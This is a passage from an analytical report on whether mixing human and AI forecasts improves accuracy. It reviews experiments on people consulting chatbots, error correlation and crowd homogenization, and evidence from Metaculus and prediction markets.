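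Some evaluations also favour AI forecasts that resemble the crowd's. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,750 markets that were still open by measuring how close its forecasts were to the market prices. The forecasts were much closer with search than without it, so this is a reasonable check that search is working. But an organiser who chose bots by this measure would tend to select those with the least to add to the market.

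### Mixed groups on other tasks

The tests with market prices combine one AI forecast with one human forecast. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) instead mixed individual people and models in groups of different sizes. The task was to judge whether news headlines were genuine, and half had been altered by swapping demographic groups, such as "men" and "women". The results show how the value of including people depends on which models they join and how much weight each member gets, although the task wasn't forecasting.

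Abels and Lenaerts measured how often pairs of judges were right or wrong on the same headlines. Their statistic, Q, is 0 when the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when, for example, one judge is never right where the other is wrong. It averaged 0.39 between people, 0.86 between models and 0.55 in mixed groups. The difference between people and models is large, but these figures aren't comparable with ordinary error correlations. If two judges are both right on 50 headlines and both wrong on 30, and each alone is right on another 10, Q is 0.88 but the correlation is 0.58.

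The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight under three kinds of weighting. The high-scoring models are those that did best on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The last column uses weights that can differ depending on whether a headline is about age, ethnicity or gender.

| Group of eight | Equal weights | One learned weight per member | Learned weights that vary by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
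| Random models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| High-scoring models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and high-scoring models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

With equal weights, replacing some randomly chosen models with people slightly reduced accuracy. Replacing some high-scoring models with people raised it by 2.4 percentage points, although the average person was right only 55% of the time. But the best single model, GPT-4o, was right on 72.1% of the headlines, more than any equally weighted group.

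Adding people helped much more when the weights could vary by topic. Mixed groups with high-scoring models then reached 81.3%, 6.1 points more than the high-scoring models alone. Groups of people gained almost 14 points from these weights, while groups of random models gained only 5, probably because the models made similar mistakes, so changing their weights corrected fewer errors.

The same gains would be hard to achieve on a forecasting panel, because learning these weights requires many answered questions from the same people on recurring topics. Headlines about three kinds of demographic group provide that, but a panel's questions vary much more and can take months to resolve. The results with equal weights are therefore a better guide for a new panel.

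*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from mixing people and models. People and 20 language models assessed business ventures before anyone knew the results. The average of the best person and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than Gemini alone. Every larger group, including one of all the people and models, also did worse than Gemini.

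That result fits the thresholds for averaging, since equal weighting gives too much weight to a much less accurate forecast. The comparison also favours the single model, because the researchers identified Gemini as the best of 20 after the results were known. An organiser choosing in advance might have picked another. Averaging protects against a bad choice, even when it is less accurate than the model that turned out to be best.

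### Whether people still add accuracy at parity

When people and AI are equally accurate and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging them equally lowers the Brier score by 0.0025, which is 2.5% of a score of 0.10. If they differ by 20 points, the score falls by 0.01, or 10%. The exact weight matters little, because any AI weight from 30% to 70% achieves at least 84% of the possible gain.

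The most useful test would average the forecasts of current bots and professionals, but no one seems to have published one. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament would suit this test because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts and there was no double counting. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* compares the two teams, and its figures are enough to roughly estimate how their average would have done.

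The bot team's deficit of 1.25 points had a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.6 points. Over 99 questions, that implies the difference between the teams' scores on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points, or 0.18 on the log scale. If the logarithms of two probabilities differ by δ, the log score of their average is about δ²/8 better than the average of their log scores. For δ = 0.18, the gain is 0.004, or 0.4 points on Metaculus's scale.

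An equal average of the professionals' and bots' forecasts would therefore have scored about 0.4 points above the midpoint of the two teams' scores. That midpoint was 0.6 points below the professionals, so the average would have finished about 0.2 points behind the professionals and 1 point ahead of the bots. This estimate is rough, partly because 27 of the questions asked for a number rather than a probability. If the gain from averaging were somewhat larger, the average would match the professionals or finish slightly ahead.

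On these questions, averaging the two teams' forecasts would have improved on the bot team's forecast but barely on the professionals'. The teams did well on different questions, but their forecasts were usually too similar for this to matter much. If the teams are equally skilled and the professionals led only by luck, averaging their forecasts should gain about 0.4 points, equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 70% to 70.3%. In the same tournament, adding a second bot's forecast to the best bot's gained about 2.5 points and cost far less than using ten professionals.

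People could improve the average more on questions where they disagree more strongly with AI, or if they forecast better than they do in these tournaments. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues for combining superforecasters with AI.

When AI forecasts are as accurate as human ones, including human forecasts in the average probably still improves accuracy somewhat. The gain is probably small if the AI forecasts already come from a pool of good bots and the questions resemble those in tournaments, and it could disappear if people consult the same models before forecasting.

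## Experiments on people who consult AI before forecasting

If all 50 members of a panel ask the same chatbot before they forecast, its errors affect the average of their forecasts even though no bot is on the panel. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied a similar influence by showing people one another's estimates.

### What happens when people see one another's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known of these experiments. In 12 groups of 12, 144 participants recruited in Zurich answered six questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime, such as how many murders the police registered in 2006. Each person estimated the answer to each question five times. Between estimates, participants saw their group's mean on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and no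 information from the others on the remaining two. They earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

When participants saw other people's estimates, the spread of their own estimates fell sharply, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The ambiguity decomposition implies that participants' mean squared error fell by about as much as the spread, so the typical participant became more accurate.

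The word "undermine" in the title refers partly to two other effects. The truth moved towards the edge of the range of estimates, and participants became more confident. The narrow range would have misled anyone who took it as a sign of reliability. The average improved slightly, especially in groups that saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the skew of the estimates. For the murder question, the mean of all first estimates was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which the researchers used as the crowd's answer, was 174, and the true number was 198. Showing people a mean that was too high raised the crowd's answer towards the truth.

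Later work suggests that this dependence on the starting point is general. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the Zurich results with a simple model and concluded that influence can improve or reduce a crowd's accuracy, depending on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends jointly on the initial estimates and on how far the network concentrates influence in a few members.

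Social influence can also make judgments more accurate. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that people's estimates improved by similar amounts whether they saw all the other estimates or only an average. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which influence made politically divided crowds more accurate, and a 2018 experiment in which a minute of small-group discussion improved on independent judgments.

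Forecasters who see one another's forecasts seem to share more errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts on 497 geopolitical questions. Members of the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams. Forecasters who had received the same randomly assigned training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so the team comparison is weaker evidence than the training comparison. If the pattern is causal, sharing a source of information matters more than sharing a method, and forecasters who consult the same chatbot can share both.

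### How everyone can improve while the crowd gets worse

A chatbot's forecast brings in information from outside the crowd, but also an error of its own. Suppose the best possible forecast for an event is 50%, and four people say 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%, which average to 50%. Each of them then consults a chatbot that says 60% and moves halfway towards it, to 40%, 45%, 65% and 70%. Everyone is now closer to 50%, and their average distance from it has fallen from 25 points to 12.5. But the crowd's average has moved from 50% to 55%, because every forecast now includes half of the chatbot's error, which doesn't cancel out as the people's own errors did.

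When everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards one AI forecast, the crowd's average moves that fraction of the way too. The result is the same as giving the AI that much weight in a hybrid aggregate, so the formula for combining two groups still applies. The table uses the invented panel of 50 people and the bots from the earlier example.

| Weight each person gives the bot | Error variance of one person | Error variance of the crowd, one shared bot | Error variance of the crowd, a different bot for each person |
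|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 14% | 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.254 | 0.225 |
| 64% | 0.421 | 0.320 | 0.272 |

A small amount of shared advice helps this crowd, because the bot's information improves the average forecast more than the added correlation hurts it. The crowd does best when members give the bot about 19% weight, and above about 38% it does worse than it would without the bot. A member gets the best individual score by giving the bot 64%. Contests that reward individual accuracy therefore encourage members to rely on AI more than is good for the crowd's average. Giving everyone a different bot reduces the damage only moderately here, because the bots make very similar errors.

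In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made individuals more accurate, but their answers converged and they lost knowledge that the AI did not have. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice largely avoided the problem, which suggests that the harm came from everyone receiving the same advice. However, simulated groups are weaker evidence than real ones.

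### How far people move towards a machine forecast

The outcome depends on how much weight people give to AI. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) estimated that weight for SAGE, the hybrid forecasting system from the IARPA competition, in a season with volunteer forecasters. Everyone saw charts of historical data, and the treatment group also saw forecasts from statistical models.

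The researchers treated each forecast as a weighted average of the person's prior belief and the machine forecast. They couldn't observe the prior beliefs of people in the treatment group, so they inferred them from the control group's forecasts on the same question at the same time. On average, people gave 86% of the weight to their own belief and 14% to the machine forecast. The better half of the forecasters gave the machine forecast about eight percentage points more weight than the others and were better at recognising when it would help. People also trusted the machine forecast more when it agreed with their own belief, which limited how much they could learn from it.

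Even this modest influence made the forecasts more alike. Their average variance was 0.073 without the machine forecasts and 0.052 with them, a fall of 29%. The paper attaches these figures to the opposite groups but describes a decrease caused by the machine, so the labels seem to be swapped. A 14% weight on one shared number should shrink the variance to 0.86² = 74% of its original value, or 0.054, which is close to the observed 0.052. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the 14% weight is itself an estimate from the same forecasts.

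The fall in variance shows that forecasts became less spread out, but Abeliuk and colleagues did not measure whether errors became more correlated. SAGE's best evidence on the aggregate comes from the later season, when people who could see machine forecasts produced a slightly better combined forecast, though the improvement was not significant. A weight of 14% would help the crowd in the table, but that result depends on the table's invented numbers. People may rely much more on a chatbot that explains its reasoning and answers objections than on a line extrapolated from a chart.

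### Chatbot advice on six forecasting questions

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment with language models, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they recruited participants from the online platform Prolific and analysed responses from the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assigned chatbot. Each person forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar–rouble exchange rate, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, and Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on its network.

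The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, without internet access. One had instructions to follow superforecasters' methods, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

Individual accuracy improved with both of the stronger assistants. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). Errors are each person's absolute error in units of the control group's standard deviation, after the researchers trimmed extreme values. The advice helped less skilled and more skilled forecasters about equally.

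Surprisingly, the deliberately biased assistant helped people as much as the good one. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of migrants, its answer was almost six times too high, yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group, so they evidently didn't just copy its numbers. Talking to either assistant may have stopped people from guessing a figure of the wrong order of magnitude, though Xu and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. If most of the benefit came from avoiding wild guesses, the benefit should be smaller on yes-or-no questions, where every answer lies between 0 and 100%.

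Schoenegger and colleagues expected the advice to make people's forecasts more alike and so reduce the crowd's accuracy. They tested diversity indirectly, by comparing the groups' medians on each question and averaging the results across questions. They didn't measure error correlation or the spread of the forecasts.

| Group | Crowd error, all six questions | Crowd error, without the Bitcoin question |
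|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant's group has the best crowd score across all six questions, but the worst when the Bitcoin question is excluded. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, and judging by the averages, this question produced more than three quarters of the control group's total error. The researchers correctly concluded that their data did not consistently support a loss of crowd accuracy, but the data don't rule one out either.

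It is also unclear whether these scores measure the crowd's error. Schoenegger and colleagues describe them as a test of the median forecasts, but their stated procedure takes medians of the dependent variable, which elsewhere in the study is each person's error. The median of people's errors can fall while the error of their median forecast rises. In the four-person example, the median individual error falls from 25 points to 12.5, while the error of the median forecast rises from zero to 5. If the scores are medians of individual errors, they can't detect the harm the test was meant to find.

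Other figures in the study are weak evidence that the advice made people more alike. With either assistant, individual errors varied less than in the control group on all six questions. But this doesn't show that people's errors became more correlated, because they would become more uniform in size whether the advice drew everyone towards the same wrong number or just prevented wild guesses.

Six questions would be too few even if crowd error were measured perfectly. Everyone in a group consulted the same assistant, so each question provides only one observation of how the assistant's error affects the crowd. Recruiting more people makes the estimate for those six questions more precise but adds no examples of the assistant being right or wrong. Even if advice had improved the crowd on five of the six questions, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. The narrow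 confidence intervals around the crowd scores, such as 0.51 to 0.53 for the superforecasting assistant, probably reflect only variation in who took part.

The study also can't compare people who use AI with people who don't, because the control group had a chatbot too. It shows that a strong assistant that discussed numbers helped individuals more than a weak one that refused to forecast.

### Advice that made errors less alike

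The clearest recent evidence on shared errors comes from medicine. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments with 576 medical trainees at a hospital in China, who learned to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. In the first, 336 trainees attended a workshop on ten cases and then diagnosed 30 more. They were randomly assigned to have AI help in the workshop, during the diagnoses, both or neither. The AI marked the nodule and gave a probability of cancer, and was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

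To measure the effect on groups, He and colleagues formed every possible committee of three within each condition and took its majority vote. They also calculated how accurate those votes would have been if the members' errors had been independent.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
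| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnoses only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

AI help during the diagnoses improved individuals by 7.7 percentage points and committees by 12.1. It also shrank the gap between the committees' actual vote and the result expected if members' errors were independent, from 5.1 points to 2.3. When trainees had AI help only in the workshop, both individuals and committees still improved, but the gap widened slightly, to 6.4 points. Learning from the same annotated examples may have taught the trainees to make the same mistakes.

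A direct count of shared mistakes supports this. When a trainee without AI misjudged a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 trainees in that condition misjudged it too, compared with about 27 if mistakes had fallen at random across the scans. With AI during the diagnoses, the average was 26, compared with about 20 expected at random. Some of the drop from 47 to 26 occurred because trainees made fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes were also less concentrated on the same scans.

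These results differ from the worked example because the trainees' errors mostly did not cancel even without AI. Many trainees misdiagnosed the same scans, so voting improved their accuracy by less than three points. The AI could correct some of those shared errors. Its own errors did not spread to everyone, since trainees who had AI help only during the diagnoses rejected its answer on two thirds of the scans it got wrong and on fewer than a quarter of those it got right. They could check its answer against the scan, whereas someone forecasting an election has no comparable way to check a chatbot's probability.

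In the second experiment, trainees who had AI help on 15 scans did better on the next 15, without help, than trainees who had never had it. Their individual accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 77.8%, and their majority vote was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1%. People can therefore learn from a shared adviser without continuing to share its errors.

The committees were simulated by drawing repeatedly from the same people and scans, so the significance tests comparing them overstate how certain the differences are. The AI was wrong on only five scans in the first experiment, too few to show how a crowd behaves when the AI is wrong. Committees that had AI help only during the diagnoses were no more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 83.3% of the time.

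### Advice compared with independent judgments

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a less favourable result from an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Participants forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then either consulted ChatGPT or discussed the question with peers, and forecast again. According to Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20 and became more accurate.

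But the experiment covered one share price in one month. If Nvidia's shares had risen enough, the same advice would have looked good. The study is evidence that a chatbot can push many people in the same direction, but it is very weak evidence about whether that direction is usually wrong.

An organiser can avoid such shifts by collecting human judgments before people see the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a version of this on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice.

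The advantage arose because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. Advice worked better when the AI was wrong, since people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the procedure gained more than it lost. It needed an extra person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of its advantage may come from that additional judgment.

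These were mostly choices between two answers, and the comparison concerns single decisions, not the average of a large crowd. Still, the result is another reason to record people's forecasts before they see any AI advice, so that the organiser, rather than each member, can decide how much weight the AI gets.

Experiments on creative ideas suggest that the type of AI exposure matters. A reanalysis summarised in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature* found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative but the set of ideas less diverse. When asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94% of the people using ChatGPT produced ideas with overlapping concepts. By contrast, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with more than 800 people, found that high exposure to AI ideas made the set more diverse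 but did not improve individual ideas. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a small experiment, ideas from deliberately varied AI characters did not make people's stories more alike. Variety among ideas is closer to spread than to error diversity, so these results can't settle what happens to forecasts. They do suggest that findings from a single assistant may not apply to others.

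### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would randomly assign whole crowds to conditions. Members could then see and discuss one another's forecasts, as they do on real platforms, without passing AI advice to people in another condition. Crowds in every condition should forecast the same questions, because differences in difficulty could otherwise hide the effect.

An experiment seems to need at least four conditions. In the first, the crowd would forecast without AI. In the second, its members would share a single assistant, and in the third, they would be divided among assistants built on different models. In the fourth, the crowd would forecast without AI, and the organiser would then average its forecast with an AI forecast that the members had not seen. Comparing the second and third would test whether different assistants preserve error diversity. The fourth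 matters because it uses the same AI information without influencing the members, and an organiser could easily do this instead of giving them assistants.

The number of questions matters more than the number of people for detecting a difference in accuracy between crowds. Suppose two crowds have Brier scores of about 0.10 and their forecasts typically differ by five percentage points. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.03. An experiment would need roughly 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.005, a twentieth of the crowd's score. With six questions, the difference would have to be about 0.036, more than a third of the crowd's score, to have the same chance of being detected.

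Researchers should record each person's forecast before and after consulting the assistant, along with the assistant's own forecast. They could then calculate how much people changed their forecasts, how the covariance between their errors changed, and whether the crowd's average improved. The assistants should be current models with search, since GPT-4-Turbo without internet access poorly represents what people consult now.

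The condition without AI may be the hardest to run because participants could consult a chatbot at home even if told not to. If many did, the comparison would understate AI's effect on the crowd, whether good or bad. Supervised sessions would prevent this but would also cut short the days of research that serious forecasters put into a question. Observational tests on live platforms don't limit research time, but without random assignment they can't easily separate AI's influence from that of other changes at the same time.

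## Evidence from live forecasting platforms

Metaculus has records of its crowd forecasts from well before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, so researchers can check whether human forecasters moved towards AI forecasts once they could consult a chatbot. Spiro, who also measured the error correlations between three language models, tested this in two ways and found no clear sign of AI influence, but both tests were too weak to rule it out.

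### Crowd forecasts before and after ChatGPT

The first test used 179 questions that opened before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023. For each, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. Spiro also calculated the "LLM pull", which is the language models' 2025 forecast minus the earlier crowd forecast. If the crowd forecast was 40% and the models' forecast was 60%, the pull is 20 percentage points upwards.

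The crowd did tend to move towards the models' forecasts. The correlation between the pull and the change in the crowd forecast was 0.20 (p = 0.007). But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro added a "resolution pull", the final outcome minus the earlier crowd forecast. The fitted equation was:

change in crowd forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × resolution pull + 0.023 × LLM pull

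The crowd thus moved about 6% of the way towards the outcome and a further 2% of the way towards the models' forecast. The 2% shift, about half a percentage point in the example, was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

The original correlation was not strong evidence of influence, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the same earlier crowd forecast. If the crowd forecast was five points too high in October, it would tend to fall afterwards, and the models' forecast would also look five points lower relative to the October figure. Across many questions, random errors like this produce a positive correlation even if nobody consults a chatbot.

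### Why the test could have missed an effect

Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The 95% confidence interval for the LLM coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the test does not rule out a shift of roughly 7% towards the model. The crowd would have moved that far if half the forecasters had consulted a model and given its answer 14% of the weight, as volunteers on the SAGE platform gave to machine forecasts. The test is evidence against a larger shift, such as if every forecaster had given the models 14%.

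Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, but 500 seems too low. The standard error would have to fall from 0.025 to about 0.009, which would take about 1,300 questions because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

The timing also made an effect hard to find. Spiro describes a three-month adoption lag, but February was only two months after ChatGPT's launch. Metaculus calculates its crowd forecast from each person's most recent prediction, with more weight on newer ones. On a question that had been open for at least eight months, the February figure could still include many predictions from before the launch. By default, Metaculus now withdraws a prediction after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, so old predictions would affect a similar test on newer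 questions less.

Another problem is that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not exist in early 2023, so anyone who copied a chatbot then would have copied a different forecast. Using these models' forecasts as an inaccurate stand-in tends to push the coefficient towards zero.

Hindsight could have the opposite effect. By 2025 the models' training data probably included news from the winter of 2022–23, so their forecasts could match the crowd's February forecast because both reflected the same events. Controlling for the final outcome doesn't fully remove this effect, since news can change a forecast without settling the question. Repeating the test around an earlier date, such as November 2021, would show how large the coefficient is when nobody has access to ChatGPT.

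Finally, Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to these models, which were much less accurate than the crowd. Spiro acknowledges that less expert forecasters may rely on AI more. Metaculus forecasters also have more reason to defer now, because the best bots are about as accurate as the platform's professionals. A result from early 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how much forecasters defer to AI in 2026.

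### Variation across questions and within them

Spiro also tested whether the variance of the crowd forecasts had fallen and found no difference (p = 0.94). But the test used one crowd forecast per question, so it measured how much forecasts varied across questions, not how much people disagreed about the same question.

Suppose individual forecasts range from 10% to 50% on one question and from 50% to 90% on another, with medians of 30% and 70%. Everyone then adopts a chatbot's answers of 30% and 70%. Forecasters no longer disagree on either question, but the two crowd forecasts are the same as before, so their variance hasn't changed. The test would therefore detect no loss of diversity.

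The spread of individual forecasts within each question would also be a more sensitive measure of AI use than the crowd forecast. If half of the forecasters give 14% of the weight in their own forecasts to an AI answer close to the crowd's average, the average barely moves, but the variance of individual forecasts falls by about 13%. Spiro's study could not detect that fall because it did not use individual forecasts.

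### Did the models inherit human biases?

Spiro's other test was for patterns of bias across topics. If forecasters were absorbing the models' biases, they should increasingly overestimate the same kinds of event as the models do. Spiro compared the average signed error of the models and the Metaculus crowd in five topics, on questions that resolved before and after November 2022. The table gives the results in percentage points, and positive numbers mean forecasts were too high.

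| Topic | Crowd's bias before | Crowd's bias after | Models' bias | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25.0 | −8.1 | +24.9 | 16 | 8 |
| Society | +13.3 | +2.7 | +16.7 | 31 | 15 |
| Health | −1.6 | +16.8 | +12.1 | 34 | 6 |
| Economics | +0.1 | +1.7 | +7.9 | 20 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | +6.8 | −6.5 | +7.4 | 90 | 19 |

The correlation between the models' biases and the crowd's was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release (p = 0.053) and −0.28 afterwards (p = 0.65). The change was not statistically significant (p = 0.92 in a permutation test, which compares it with the changes that arise when the data are randomly shuffled). These results provide no evidence that the crowd picked up the models' biases, and no good evidence that the two sets of biases diverged.

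The apparent reversal depends on one topic, technology, which has only 24 questions. Without it, the correlation would be 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 afterwards. Averages over so few questions are also noisy. The crowd's typical error on a single question was about 29 percentage points, so its average bias over eight questions has a standard error of about 10 points.

Spiro considers the earlier correlation the most important result, and concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. On this view, AI is dangerous mainly because it confirms mistakes people already make. Someone who might have changed their mind after talking to a colleague instead consults a model with the same bias and becomes more confident.

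The idea is plausible, since language models learn from human writing, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The models and the crowd answered the same questions, so chance outcomes shift their measured biases in the same direction. Suppose 16 technology events each had a 50% chance of happening, and only five did. Every forecaster who correctly said 50% would appear to have a bias of +19 points.

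This could also explain why the correlation fell. Spiro's table gives one model bias per topic, apparently calculated from both periods together, and about three quarters of the questions resolved in the earlier period. So the models' biases would share more chance error with the crowd's biases from the earlier period than with those from the later one. A better test would calculate the models' biases on half of the questions in each topic and the crowd's on the other half.

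If Spiro's reading is right, inherited biases would make the errors of human and AI averages more correlated even when the human crowd never consults AI. This would reduce the gain from combining the two averages.

Spiro also suggests that technologically literate forecasters may have noticed AI's overconfidence about technology and corrected for it. That would explain why the crowd's bias on technology changed sign, but so would a different mix of questions after 2022. Eight questions are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

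### How far AI has entered real crowds since 2025

Far more forecasters could be using AI now than in early 2023, but it isn't clear how many do. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use it, but doesn't estimate how many or how often they adopt its probabilities. Getting a probability from AI is easy. When Alexander tried FutureSearch's forecasting system, it produced one with 212 sources in five minutes for $8.

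Forecasts bought from different companies may come from the same model. In a survey after the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, Metaculus found that the ten highest-ranked respondents who had built their own bots all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. They may have combined it with other models, but people who consulted several of these bots would still be relying partly on the same model.

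Metaculus still excludes bots from its crowd forecast by default and labels aggregates that count them "Include Bots". Excluding bots keeps a large number of them from dominating the median, but a person who copies a bot's probability counts as a human forecaster.

Prediction markets combine forecasts through trades, so an AI system can influence the price in proportion to the money behind it. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another claimed to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by a wide margin. Alexander believes these accounts, but they come from people selling AI forecasts, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The accounts also don't show what share of trades AI systems make.

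If the profits are real, these systems were correcting some prices, at least at first. But the Kalshi trader also told Alexander that the AI had taken most of the easy money and that people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. If such systems come to dominate a market, their shared mistakes could enter the price. Other traders could still profit by correcting those mistakes, but only if they have information the AI systems lack and enough money to trade on it. An organiser who averages prices from several markets could also get less independent information, because the same AI systems may trade on all of them.

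Bots have also become prominent in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 questions in which people and bots compete directly. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. Alexander reports that in July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, ahead of the best person with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. Those standings were provisional, and the current autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

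These rankings involve a lot of luck. The Preseen bot that came third in spring was about 40th when Alexander checked the summer standings, and only two of the people in spring's top ten were in the top ten again. De Neufville compares the results to exhibition matches. The rankings don't directly measure homogenization, because five bots can reach the top ten with nearly identical forecasts or with very different ones. But the bots' success gives human competitors a stronger reason to consult them.

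There is some evidence that professionals' and bots' forecasts have become more alike. Based on the confidence intervals Metaculus published for its team comparisons, the gap between the two teams' scores on each question had a standard deviation of about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 (93 questions) and about 18 points in spring 2026 (99 questions). The smaller figure means that the teams usually gave the actual outcome more similar probabilities.

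This doesn't show that people are copying AI, because the bots became much more accurate over the same period and may have moved closer to the professionals. The questions also differed, and a few very bad forecasts can greatly increase the standard deviation. If the summer comparison that Wilson reports covered about 100 questions, its standard deviation was about 32 points, so much of the apparent convergence in spring may have been temporary.

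### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Forecasters can become more alike by finding the same good evidence or by adopting the same mistake, and their agreement alone doesn't show which happened. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question. All three forecasts may be sensible inferences from the long record of failed attempts to prevent colds, or they may all overlook the same thing.

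The outcome of a single event is weak evidence of forecasters' accuracy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander recalls that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) that year. AI did solve one. Alexander sees this as part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress. Taken alone, it could also be consistent with accurate forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20.

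The ambiguity decomposition can separate the two explanations if many questions have resolved, because a crowd's Brier score equals the average individual score minus the spread of the forecasts. In both cases of this invented example, the spread halves and the average individual becomes more accurate after people start using AI.

| Situation | Average individual Brier score | Spread | Crowd's Brier score |
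|---|---|---|---|
| Before people use AI | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| After, mostly shared evidence | 0.110 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| After, mostly shared mistakes | 0.130 | 0.020 | 0.110 |

When people converge mainly on good evidence, their individual scores improve by more than the spread falls, so the crowd gets better. The crowd gets worse when they converge mainly on mistakes, because the spread then falls by more than the scores improve. An organiser needs to measure both the spread and the individual scores to tell these cases apart.

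Forecasts from different years are hard to compare because one year's questions may be easier than another's. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't on the same questions would help, but those who choose to use it may differ in skill or effort. Recording each person's forecasts before and after they consult AI would avoid that problem.

Metaculus already has much of the other data such a study would need. Its published plan for bot tournaments includes 300 to 500 questions per season, most of them from the site's regular feed, so that it can compare bots with the human crowd. Metaculus also designed the original tournament so that bots answered Quarterly Cup questions before it revealed the crowd forecast. Those forecasts therefore show what AI predicted at the time without copying the crowd, which Spiro's retrospective forecasts cannot show.

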